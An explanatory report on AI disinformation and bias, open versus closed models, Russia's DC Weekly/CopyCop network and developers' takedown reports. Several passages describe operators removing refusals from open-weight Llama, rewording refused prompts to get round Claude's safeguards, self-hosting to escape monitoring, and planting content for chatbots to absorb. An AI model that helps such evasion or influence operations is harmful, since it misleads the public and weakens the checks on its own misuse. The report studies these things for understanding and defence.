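# Disinformation and bias from generative AI, and what openness does about them

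## What disinformation, bias and openness mean for generative models

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to an instruction. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and image generators such as Stable Diffusion run on such models. The ability to draft a letter also lets a model draft a fake news story. Models learn from very large collections of human writing and pictures, and they pick up the errors and prejudices in those collections. Developers differ in how much of their work they publish. Some offer a closed model, which outsiders can use only through the developer's own service. Others post the trained model online for anyone to download and alter, and a few also publish the material they trained it on. Researchers disagree about whether publishing more reduces disinformation and bias or makes them worse, partly because these terms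 are used loosely.

### Disinformation, misinformation and social bias

The European Commission's *online disinformation* page defines disinformation as false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive, or for economic or political gain, and that may cause public harm. Misinformation is such content spread without harmful intent, though it can still do damage. If a propaganda office makes up a story about a poisoned reservoir, it is spreading disinformation, while a worried resident who believes the story and forwards it unchanged is spreading misinformation. *Information disorder* (Wardle and Derakhshan, 2017), a report for the Council of Europe, draws a similar line and adds the term mal-information for genuine material that people spread to cause harm.

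A definition of disinformation that depends on intent is hard to apply because nobody can observe intent directly. *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024), a European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) study of how the EU and the largest online platforms use the term, acknowledges that telling deliberate from accidental deception is difficult and often may be impossible. Generative models make this harder because the intent belongs to whoever uses the model and leaves no mark on the text. Investigators therefore often look instead for an influence operation, which is a coordinated and usually covert effort to sway opinion, often on behalf of a state. Coordination leaves traces, such as accounts that post the same wording within minutes of each other.

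Social bias is a systematic skew in how a model portrays or treats people according to the group they belong to, such as their sex, race, religion or dialect. An image generator that draws nearly every engineer as a man is biased in how it portrays people. A screening tool that marks down equally good job applicants because of how they write is biased in how it treats them. A single output almost never proves either kind of bias. Ninety-five men in a hundred pictures of engineers would show a pattern, but judging whether it is biased requires a standard for the right number, such as half or the share of men among real engineers. An audit, meaning a systematic outside test of a model or dataset, has to state its standard for its result to mean anything.

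### How developers build a model, and where the faults get in

*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of a language model into training, evaluation and deployment. Training begins with pre-training on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, most of it scraped from the internet and usually uncurated. One widely used collection, the Pile, combines 22 smaller datasets into 825 gigabytes. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each attempt the training code slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how an input becomes an output, to improve its predictions. Image generators learn from captioned pictures and depend on their training data in the same way.

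This procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. A false claim that appears on thousands of pages can affect the weights more than a correction that appears on one. This gives propagandists a reason to plant content online for large language models (LLMs) to learn or later retrieve, a practice known as LLM grooming. The procedure also introduces bias. Eiras and colleagues note that internet text leans towards liberal, culturally Western, English-speaking people, so a model that reflects the internet faithfully will serve those people best.

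Next, in post-training, developers first train the model on a much smaller set of good example answers. Meta reported better results with its Llama 2 model after setting aside millions of outside examples and relying on fewer, higher-quality ones of its own. People then compare the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. The developers use these judgements to train a separate reward model that predicts human preferences, and they adjust the main model until it scores well. This training shapes much of a chatbot's manner, including most of what it refuses to do, and causes some of its faults. If the raters reward confident answers over correct ones, the model will drift towards confidence. Because the datasets are small, the tastes of a few raters, or the rules of whoever instructs them, can set the defaults for millions of users.

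Evaluation does not introduce faults into a model, but gaps in the tests can leave existing faults undetected. Developers run public benchmarks, private tests and sometimes safety tests in which people try to provoke harmful output. A company that never tests how its model treats different dialects will not know before release whether the model is biased against any of them.

At deployment, code runs the finished weights to produce answers. A system prompt and retrieval can also affect those answers. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the deployer gives the model before the user's message. Changing one sentence of it can shift the tone or slant of every later answer without retraining. With retrieval, the system fetches web pages or documents at the time of the question and answers from them. This keeps answers current but makes them depend on what the search finds. That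 is a particular problem in a data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published so little that poor ones dominate the results.

A false statement from a model can have different causes. A user may have asked for it, in which case the only protection inside the model is its post-training to refuse such requests. Or the model may have invented it, which is usually called hallucination. For example, it may continue a text plausibly by supplying a court ruling that no court ever gave. Or the system may have retrieved a false page and repeated it, in which case the summary can be accurate and still mislead the reader. Eiras and colleagues use a coarser division, between malicious use and the misguidance of vulnerable people, but separating invention from repetition is useful because the remedies differ. Better training can reduce invention, but it helps much less with a bad source, where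 the remedy is to choose sources more carefully.

These causes can also combine. An influence operation plants an article, a chatbot retrieves it, and a reader who asked in good faith passes it on, which turns disinformation into misinformation. A falsehood that the model absorbed during training and produces without retrieving anything is hard to classify, because from outside it looks just like one the model invented. The surest way to tell is to search the training data, if the developer has published them.

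Bias can similarly be separated into the part that comes from the training data and the part that the model adds. Suppose that women appear in 40 of every 100 training pictures of doctors, but in only 20 of every 100 generated ones. Against a standard of equal numbers of men and women, the data are off by 10 percentage points and the output by 30. The model has added the other 20 points, which are called bias amplification. An auditor without the training data can measure the 30 points but can't tell how many of them the model added. Even an auditor who has the data must first decide which pictures count as pictures of doctors.

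Bias can also pass from a model to its users. A recruiter may come to picture doctors as men after seeing enough generated images of male doctors, or may accept a biased recommendation without checking it. Inspecting the model can't show how often this happens, so researchers have to run experiments with its users.

### Openness as a set of separate choices

The phrase "open source" comes from software, where the main thing to share is the source code. A generative model has more parts. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023) lists the architecture (the code that fixes the model's structure), the weights, the training data, the code that trains the model and the code that runs it, and points out that a developer can release or withhold each independently. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) similarly describes openness as a spectrum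 that depends on which components, including documentation, developers publish. Evaluations and system prompts also belong on the list.

Which part matters depends on what an outsider wants to do. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls the weights especially significant for governance, because they hold the result of very expensive training and anyone who has them can train the model further for their own purposes. But weights are billions of numbers that don't show what data produced them, so someone who wants to trace a stereotype to its source needs the training data. To find out why a chatbot's political answers changed overnight, an outsider would look first at the system prompt.

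According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large expert review, most models that people call open source are really open-weight, meaning the developer shares the weights but not the training code or datasets. Meta's Llama models are an example, and they also carry a restrictive licence. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and evaluations.

Eiras and colleagues tried to replace the labels with grades. They graded each component of a model separately, on one scale for code and another for data, counting the weights as data. A shorter conference version, *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), spells out the steps:

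| Grade | Code (C1 to C5) | Data, including weights (D1 to D5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No public release | No public release |
| 2 | Public, highly restrictive licence | Access through a paid interface only |
| 3 | Public, moderately restrictive licence | Public, highly or moderately restrictive licence |
| 4 | Public, slightly restrictive licence | Public, slightly restrictive licence |
| 5 | Public, no restrictions | Public, no restrictions |

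One measure of how restrictive a licence is gives one point for each of five permissions: research use, commercial use, free modification, copyright in derived works, and the right to release derived works under another licence. The common Apache 2.0 licence scores five. The Llama 2 licence scores three, because it allows research use, commercial use (for companies with up to 700 million monthly users) and copyright in derived works, but not free modification or the release of derived works under another licence.

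They then graded 45 language models released between 2019 and early 2024, most of which they chose for high user ratings, citations or downloads. Weights and the code that runs them were open about as often as they were closed. Fine-tuning data, preference data and especially the code and data for safety evaluations were mostly closed. Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral AI, follows this pattern, with a D5 for its weights and a D1 for its training data. Pythia, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, was one of the exceptions, with grade 5 for its training code, bulk training data and weights.

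The scale has some oddities. Because D2 covers access through a paid interface, the weights of Gemini and Claude 2 count as "semi-open", although no outsider could download them. The scale also gives no credit for documentation, as Eiras and colleagues acknowledge. The papers on Falcon and GLM-130B describe their training in considerable detail, yet both models get a C1 for pre-training code, the same as GPT-4, whose report omits such details. The scale also has no grade for the system prompt.

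They also found that open models performed worse. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between competing answers, Pythia had a rating of 896 and GPT-4 had 1,259. Openness is unlikely to be the only reason. Pythia dates from 2022 and its largest version has 12 billion parameters, and T5, their other example of a very open and weak model, dates from 2019.

### What has changed since 2024

The survey is now a historical record, and its two main findings have aged differently.

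The performance gap has shrunk a great deal, at least for open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match the best closed models' earlier scores. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), using other measures, had put the lag at about four months in September. These figures are for models with downloadable weights, so they don't show whether a fully open model can keep up.

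Openness about training data has, if anything, declined. The Open Source Initiative, which also defined open-source software, released a definition of open-source AI in October 2024, according to its *State of the Source at ATO 2025*. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, the organisation argues that weights alone do not give people enough access to study and modify a system. Few prominent developers have met the standard. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none provided the description of its training data that the definition requires.

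Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied the download history of 851,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Models that disclosed available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Part of this fall reflects a change in which models are popular, from mostly small programs for classifying or indexing text and images to much larger models that are more often generative. This offers little reassurance about disinformation and bias, because generative models are the ones that matter for those problems.

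Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, and training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. The researchers had rewritten many of the indicators and added new companies, so the two averages are not strictly comparable, but they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to share. Companies that release their weights vary widely in what else they disclose. Among developers whose flagship models are open, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

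Laws, however, have begun to require disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and California has passed a similar rule. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) reports that a search for the European summaries had found only four by January 20, 2026, none of them from a leading commercial chatbot company. The search may have missed some, because the Act does not say exactly where a summary must appear. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that full compliance would be enough, because a summary of what is in a dataset leaves out the practices and reasoning that shaped it.

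### The dispute over open release

Eiras and colleagues conclude that the benefits of open release outweigh its risks. On bias, they argue that outsiders can search open datasets for toxic material, examine the internal workings of open models, and adapt those models to languages and communities that large companies neglect. They admit that nobody yet knows how far such adaptation can reduce bias. On disinformation, they distinguish making false content from spreading it. They rate the skill and resources needed to target an individual as low and those needed to sway public opinion as very high, because a mass campaign needs many accounts and extensive infrastructure, which platforms can detect. They judge existing safeguards to be "excellent" but give no detection rate.

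They also deny that closed models are a safe alternative. They grant that several studies found fewer safety problems in closed models, but reply that users can also get around closed models' safeguards with prompts, and that closed weights sometimes leak. They would judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what closed models and older technology already allow.

Seger and colleagues agree that open release has done more good than harm so far, but they argue that developers should not openly release some highly capable models, at least at first. They define highly capable models as those that often match or beat people across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Once the weights are public, users can strip out safeguards or train the model for harmful purposes without oversight, and the developer cannot undo the release. Seger and colleagues list influence operations among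 the possible misuses and cite an experiment called CounterCloud, in which a system built on a language model picked out political articles, wrote and published counter-narratives, and promoted them through tweets and fake journalist profiles. As they describe it, the experiment tested whether a system could produce such content, and it provides little evidence about whether readers would believe it.

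They also expect flaws to spread. Products that other companies build on a biased base model inherit its bias and may never receive a later correction. Users have good reason to install updates to ordinary software, but a safety update to a model often removes something the model could do before, so some users will prefer the old version. Eiras and colleagues accept that nobody can recall a released model, but expect old models to lose their appeal as better closed models with closer monitoring appear. That reply was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because anyone who wants an unmonitored model can now download one about three months behind the best.

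Some of the disagreement is over what "open source" means. Eiras and colleagues generally use it to mean that everything is public, including the datasets, while Seger and colleagues use it for any model whose architecture and weights are public. Most of the misuse that Seger and colleagues fear requires only the weights, but several of the benefits that Eiras and colleagues promise, particularly for tracing bias, require the data. A typical open-weight release therefore carries those risks without providing all the benefits.

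Seger and colleagues think developers could get many of the benefits of open release in other ways. They could release a model in stages and watch what happens, give independently selected auditors privileged access, have outside specialists attack the model before release, or pay members of the public who report problems. They concede that these methods have shortcomings. The obvious one is that somebody has to decide who gets access, while Eiras and colleagues see the main advantage of open release as letting anyone examine a model without asking permission.

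## A Russian propaganda network before and after it adopted AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared what DC Weekly, a fake American news site in a Russian influence operation, published before and after its operators began using AI in September 2023. Such a comparison can show how much a language model helps people who already produce propaganda without one, which experiments such as CounterCloud cannot. Outsiders can rarely make one because propagandists don't announce a change of method, but DC Weekly's operators revealed theirs by accident.

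### A news site made mostly of filler

The operators built DC Weekly from an off-the-shelf publishing template and invented its journalists. They filled it with news taken from other outlets and added more than a dozen made-up stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine. The copied news was probably there to make the site look genuine to someone who followed a link to a made-up story. One such story claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, and so did members of the US Congress. The BBC exposed the site in December 2023 together with the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, where several of the paper's authors work.

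Most of the study's numbers therefore describe filler. If the site doubled its output, it would not necessarily have published twice as many invented stories.

### How leaked prompts dated the switch

The Clemson researchers had identified DC Weekly before the BBC published its report, and by then had downloaded nearly everything the site had posted since June 2021, using a public interface that comes with its publishing software. Their study used the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

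Until September 20 of that year, they could trace every story to a small group of websites, mainly The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. The operators copied the text word for word and at most replaced the source's name with DC Weekly's. From September 20, a search for a phrase from a DC Weekly story found no match elsewhere. Yet many stories had the same facts, quotations and pictures as an article published elsewhere that day, so someone was rewriting the articles.

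Text left in the articles by mistake showed that the operators were using AI. One story from the first day carried a notice that it had been "generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model" and did not necessarily reflect the views of Fox News, from which the operators had evidently taken the story. A model's description of itself is not fully reliable, so the notice is better evidence that the model was OpenAI's than that it was GPT-3. The notice and the change in the text both date the adoption of AI to the same day.

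Other leaks revealed parts of the instructions. One article had a note under it about its cynical tone towards the US government and NATO. Another note described an article that "favors Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light". The operators also had the model score possible source articles for importance. It gave a Fox News story about alleged abuses by the US tax authority a score of 75, with a short justification. Wack and colleagues presume that the operators used the scores to help decide what to publish on the site.

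OpenAI's model was closed, and its refusals did not prevent any of this. That is not very surprising, since a request to rewrite a news story in a more cynical tone looks much like ordinary editing.

### Did AI cause the rise in output?

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the earlier period. Output had fallen sharply in the two months just before the switch, so a comparison with those months would have made the increase look larger. The researchers also ran a regression discontinuity analysis, which fits one trend to the weeks before a date and another to the weeks after it, and tests for a jump between them. They found a significant jump. But this kind of test depends heavily on the weeks closest to the date, and those just before the switch were in the slow period, so the 2.4 figure is the more cautious result.

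Nobody outside the operation knows what caused the lull. The operators may have slowed down while they built the new system, or they may have lost money or staff and then recovered, in which case some of the increase attributed to AI was recovery. Wack and colleagues say they cannot rule out other changes inside the operation. The operators are known to have switched their main sources to Fox News and Russian state media, and the Hamas-led attack on Israel on October 7 added a major story to the news.

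It is also unclear how AI would have raised output. Copying and pasting an article already takes very little work, and asking a model to rewrite it can only add a step. If AI raised output, it must have saved work elsewhere. The scoring system could have taken over the choice of articles, translation opened up Russian-language sources, and the instructions about tone made mainstream articles usable even if they lacked the desired slant. But an ordinary script with no language model could also have copied articles in bulk, so the 2.4 figure is probably best read as the effect of automating the whole site. The study has no comparison site that automated without AI, so it can't separate the effect of AI from that of automation.

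Rewriting had one clear advantage over copying. Before the switch, anyone could have exposed DC Weekly by pasting one of its sentences into a search engine, but this no longer worked afterwards.

### A wider range of topics

To measure breadth, the researchers used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words which tend to occur together and then describes each article as a mixture of the resulting topics. They settled on 28 topics. For each article they calculated the entropy of the mixture:

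H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the article that is about a given topic, and the sum runs over all 28 topics. An article entirely about one topic has an entropy of 0. With natural logarithms, an even split between two topics gives 0.69 and an even split among all 28 gives 3.33.

Average entropy rose 55%, from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it, though the paper calls the later value "almost twice" the earlier one. In an article with just two topics, this increase would mean the minor topic grew from about a twelfth of the text to about a sixth. Entropy rose for every number of topics the researchers tried, from 4 to 48.

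This is an awkward measure of a site's breadth, because it describes how mixed the individual articles are. A site with 28 articles, each about a single, different topic, would score 0. The researchers also fitted a separate topic model to each period, so the topics are not the same before and after.

A second test gives better evidence that the coverage changed. The researchers used an open-weight language model from Meta to score how strongly each article supported a simple statement, then compared articles from June 2023 with articles from October 2023.

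| Statement | Mean score, June | Mean score, October |
|---|---|---|
| The text mentions guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| The text mentions crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| This is US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| This is international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Talk of guns and crime both rose considerably even after the researchers controlled for mentions of Ukraine and Israel, so the new sources are a more likely explanation than the wars in those countries. AI may have contributed by making Fox News stories usable, but Wack and colleagues accept that the operators may not have intended the shift in topics.

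### Persuasion and credibility

More filler would have been of little use to the operators if readers had found it less convincing, so the researchers tested whether they did. They randomly drew ten articles from each period that mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, keeping to one subject so that the change in topics would not distort the result. They recruited 892 American adults through the survey platform Prolific, balanced by age, gender and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 880 after dropping eight who finished in under 90 seconds and four who failed an attention check.

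Each participant saw material from only one of the two periods, laid out as it had appeared on the site. The researchers had agreed on the main thesis of each article. Participants used five-point scales to rate how much they agreed with that thesis and how credible they found the website.

Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI rewrites, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.513), or about a twentieth of a point on the original five-point scale. People were no less willing to share the rewrites than the copied articles.

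The survey found no significant difference, but one may still exist, because ten articles per period is a small sample of a site that published thousands. Still, the AI rewrites did about as well as the copied articles, which came from outlets with professional writers of slanted news. The survey can't show the effect on DC Weekly's actual visitors, who, unlike the respondents, weren't paid to read to the end. The site also consisted mostly of filler, so a sample of its articles is little evidence of how persuasive something like the yacht story was.

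### From OpenAI's model to private servers

In the months after the BBC's report, the operators launched several sites that posed as local news outlets in other American cities and used the same methods, including AI. Researchers call the wider network CopyCop or Storm-1516, and they attribute many of its websites to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who lives in Moscow. Reports summarised by EDMO describe the same pattern as at DC Weekly: Dougan sets up the sites and fills them with articles rewritten by AI, and custom-made fake stories follow later.

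*CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report from the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, judges it very likely that the network now runs language models on its own servers instead of paying a Western AI service. The models are probably versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 altered to remove its refusals.

Some of the evidence comes from Dougan himself. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news" and that the existing ones had a Western bias. He said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to train models on, and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama. In June 2025 he told French journalists that the operation did not rely on commercial services, and their footage showed a script that calls software for running models locally. Dougan's claims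 need corroboration because he enjoys publicity. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) reports that after the *Washington Post* described his work with Russian military intelligence, he sent the article to all of his friends.

The evidence that the network ran AI models on its own servers is fairly strong. In March 2025, a web address connected to Dougan hosted a login page for a chat program commonly used with self-hosted models. A month earlier, an article on one of the network's sites had included a stray AI reply that gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2023. The closest match that Recorded Future found among Llama models has a cutoff of March 2023. This match is loose, since models often get their own cutoff dates slightly wrong. Recorded Future then picked out two altered versions largely because they were the most popular, so its identification of the exact model is a guess.

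Recorded Future's information on funding comes from the *Washington Post* and the US Treasury, which both say that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, paid for the servers. The *Post*'s story, which Dissent (2024) excerpted in *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show*, drew on Russian documents that a European intelligence service had obtained.

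A hack of Dougan's devices, published in November 2026, partly supports this account. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, financed Dougan's activity. In 2022 and 2023, an associate regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running the fake websites. Earlier press reports had placed this associate in GRU Unit 29155, which handles sabotage and political influence. The payments overlap with DC Weekly's most active period, but they were for websites and do not prove who paid for AI servers later.

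The hacked data came from an anonymous source and are incomplete. According to *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026), the German newsroom CORRECTIV checked samples against other data where it could, and one person confirmed sending Dougan an email found in the leak. The leak also includes a simulation of the program Dougan developed to mass-distribute disinformation articles using AI. This might eventually let investigators test Recorded Future's guess about the model.

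### What the move gained and cost

The move made the network independent of Western companies, which could no longer monitor its requests or shut down its account. It may also have given the network a model it could train towards the Russian government's views. It is less clear that the network gained any new ability, because OpenAI's model had already rewritten and slanted the same kind of article for DC Weekly. We can't tell from one network how much harm this independence adds, which is its marginal risk.

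The altered models may also have become less reliable at following instructions in general. Recorded Future argues that removing refusals can have this effect, and it found signs of it on the network's sites. The operators wanted answers in JSON, a structured format that other software can read, but some pages carried model-generated messages that the source text was unclear and more context was needed. A supposed exclusive from June 2025 about Russian plans for a massive attack on Ukraine ended with a model-generated note that the rewrite aimed to be clear and concise.

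But DC Weekly had made the same kind of mistake with an unaltered OpenAI model. Neither study gives an error rate, so it's hard to tell whether the alterations made mistakes more common. The Llama model is also small, with about 8 billion parameters, and small models tend to make more mistakes. The simplest explanation for the published errors in both cases is that nobody read the articles before publishing them.

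### Many sites, few stories that travelled

Recorded Future put the number of new sites in 2025 at over 300 by September. It had counted 94 aimed at the German election in February and at least 200 others since. Most of the others posed as French news outlets, and 35 as American ones. The operators also invented a fact-checking organisation with pages in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, languages the network had not used before. Language models make this kind of expansion easy. The operators were not always careful, and some of these pages still carried the masthead of the template's demonstration site, "The World Times".

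The total overstates the number of different sites. In March 2025 the operators began to mirror French sites, putting the same site at a second address in case they lost the first. More than 30 of the addresses on Recorded Future's French list are mirrors.

The operators registered all 35 American sites on January 29, 2025. By the time of the report in September, only six had carried one of the network's original planted stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 had published nothing but rewritten news. Recorded Future thinks the operators register sites in batches and leave them idle or posting filler until they need somewhere to publish a fake story. Dougan has also talked about planting content for chatbots to absorb, and a site built for that purpose would not need human readers.

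When the operators do use a site, they can cite it as a source on another. On June 27, 2025, a site impersonating Armenia's Green Party accused a French nuclear company of helping to bury waste in an Armenian national park. The article cited "French media reports" and linked to a story published two days earlier on a fake French news site that the same network ran. Social media accounts with a record of promoting the network then spread the claim.

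Much of the network's reach comes from these accounts, some of which belong to influencers with real followers. Recorded Future rates that reach on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, which has six categories, from posts that stay within one community on one platform up to stories that provoke a political response or a risk of violence. CopyCop's stories routinely reach categories three and four, meaning they spread across several platforms or get into the mainstream media. Recorded Future cites the BBC's report on the yachts as a precedent for category five, where prominent people repeat a story. It also notes that another Russian network, Portal Kombat, probably publishes more than CopyCop, but that CopyCop's stories break out more consistently. Volume therefore seems a poor guide to reach. The scale measures only how far a story spreads, so a story in category five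 may still have persuaded few people.

### The network in 2026

In 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Dougan and others behind the campaign, and in December Germany summoned the Russian ambassador. The network continued, and Hock reports that in 2026 it tried to stir up voters before state elections in Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania. *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026), from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, describes four false stories about the Baltic states that accounts linked to the network started or helped to spread between July 30 and August 17.

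Before the US midterm elections in November, the network targeted three Democratic candidates for the Senate, according to YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026). The newsletter Uniting Now reports in *New Leak Reveals How American Fugitive Helped Russia Interfere* (2026) that the network used deepfakes and impersonated real local television stations to spread invented scandals about the candidates. Both outlets are small, and Uniting Now gives no audience figures for the fakes.

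The Baltic and American campaigns both used the names of real media organisations. In the Baltic campaign, the accounts copied the websites and logos of reputable outlets. The network had impersonated real outlets before, including the BBC. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that the use of this tactic across Russian disinformation in general grew by 850% in a year. A copied logo gives a site the reputation of the real outlet, so the operator has less need for thousands of filler articles to make an unknown site look respectable.

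Dougan seems to have gained little from this. Lyndell reports that by March 2026 Dougan was complaining to friends in Moscow about poor earnings and Russian internet censorship, and that security officials had grown tired of Dougan still trying to sell them services. The Baltic campaign began four months later.

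## Influence campaigns caught on closed models, and the extra risk from open ones

Recorded Future had to infer from stray text and a login page that CopyCop ran its own models. When an influence operation uses a closed model, by contrast, the developer can read what the operators type. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations it caught this way, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now does the same. The reports show in unusual detail what propagandists want from a chatbot, and give some idea of what investigators lose when the same people download a model instead.

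### A front research centre and seven invented journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes two campaigns whose accounts the company had banned. OpenAI named the Russian one Dark Clark and the Iranian one Bogus Bylines.

Dark Clark worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators set up a Social Research Center, supposedly to study the Indian diaspora in the region. Under the invented name Mia Clark, they hired local researchers on salary, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*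 (Lautman, 2026). The genuine research was probably meant to make the centre look respectable, like the copied news on DC Weekly.

ChatGPT had little to do with that research. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators mostly used it to write reports to their superiors. A minority of the work was fake material, including forged "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

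The operators' most successful hoax was in Peru. Posing as education officials in Lima, they emailed schools instructions to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The operators said some schools complied and sent back photographs, and a Peruvian outlet did report one such event. After a Polish outlet picked up the story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI placed Dark Clark in category five of six on the Breakout Scale, higher than any other operation it had reported disrupting.

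That rating is weak evidence of AI's impact, because the hoax spread through emails in the name of a real authority and stories in real news outlets. ChatGPT's clearest contribution was writing reports on the hoax for the operators' bosses. Some of these reports exaggerated the operators' successes or credited them with events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI had to look for outside evidence of what the reports described.

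Bogus Bylines relied more on ChatGPT. The operators invented seven journalists and used the model to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. About a dozen mostly small and midsize outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The London-based Middle East Monitor ran at least 21, under four of the seven invented names. Another outlet, the American site Daily Kos, lets anyone post in its community section without review, so an article there doesn't show that an editor accepted it.

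The operators also used ChatGPT to write social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI concluded that placing stories in established outlets had reached more people than fake accounts had. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, although follower counts don't measure how many people read a given article.

Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Clemson hub that studied DC Weekly, told NPR that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut but that the Iranians had gained more from it, because it gave them prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thinks a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to produce such prose a few years ago. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by comparing acceptance rates with and without the model.

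### What the developers could see and stop

ChatGPT is not officially available in Russia or Iran, and both groups reached it through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. The language of the prompts and the content of the internal reports helped identify them. Without those reports, outsiders might still think that a Peruvian school had held an unusual event on its own initiative.

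However, the bans came late. If the Iranian operators used ChatGPT from their first known article to their last, they had access to it for about fifteen months. A ban also doesn't remove material that has already been published. The Daily Kos posts were still online when NPR wrote about them.

Refusals also limited what some accounts could get from the model. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One group posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. It also asked for insults against Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, but the model refused to write personal attacks. The other group asked for cartoons attacking American tariffs and specified that they should show President Trump but not Xi Jinping. When one user asked for a system to monitor "key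 persons" on social media, the model gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. Most of the posts OpenAI traced got little or no response.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare material for a radio station founded by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. The operator also had Claude draft staff contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, write criteria for scoring employees' articles, and recommend whom to keep and whom to fire. When the operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them, Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. In a Malaysian case, an operator reworded refused requests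 more blandly and kept building the same thing. The refusals blocked some of the worst requests but did not stop either operation.

Anthropic found the Central African operator only after a tip from the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner. According to Lautman, the same group had found invoices showing that Politology, a Russian influence network, paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. A customer banned by one company can therefore keep using the other's model unless the two companies share what they know. Both say they do so to some extent.

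| Operation | Model | Main route to the public | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark, Latin America | ChatGPT | Hoaxes and stories in real news outlets | 5 |
| Russian-run radio, Central African Republic | Claude | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram, local news | 4 |
| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Claude | Sympathetic channels on several platforms | 3 |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Claude | Videos and livestreams | 3 |
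| French advertising agency's fake newsrooms | Claude | About 70 websites and over 300 X accounts | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform | Claude | About 1,000 fake X accounts | 2 |
| China-linked posts on technology and tariffs | ChatGPT | Fake X accounts | 1 |

These are the companies' own ratings of operations they caught, and a middle rating can be a poor guide to how many people an operation reached. The Bangladeshi operation is in category three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. The extreme cases are more informative. The French agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and got almost no response, while a single radio station reached ordinary listeners every day.

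### What takedown reports leave out

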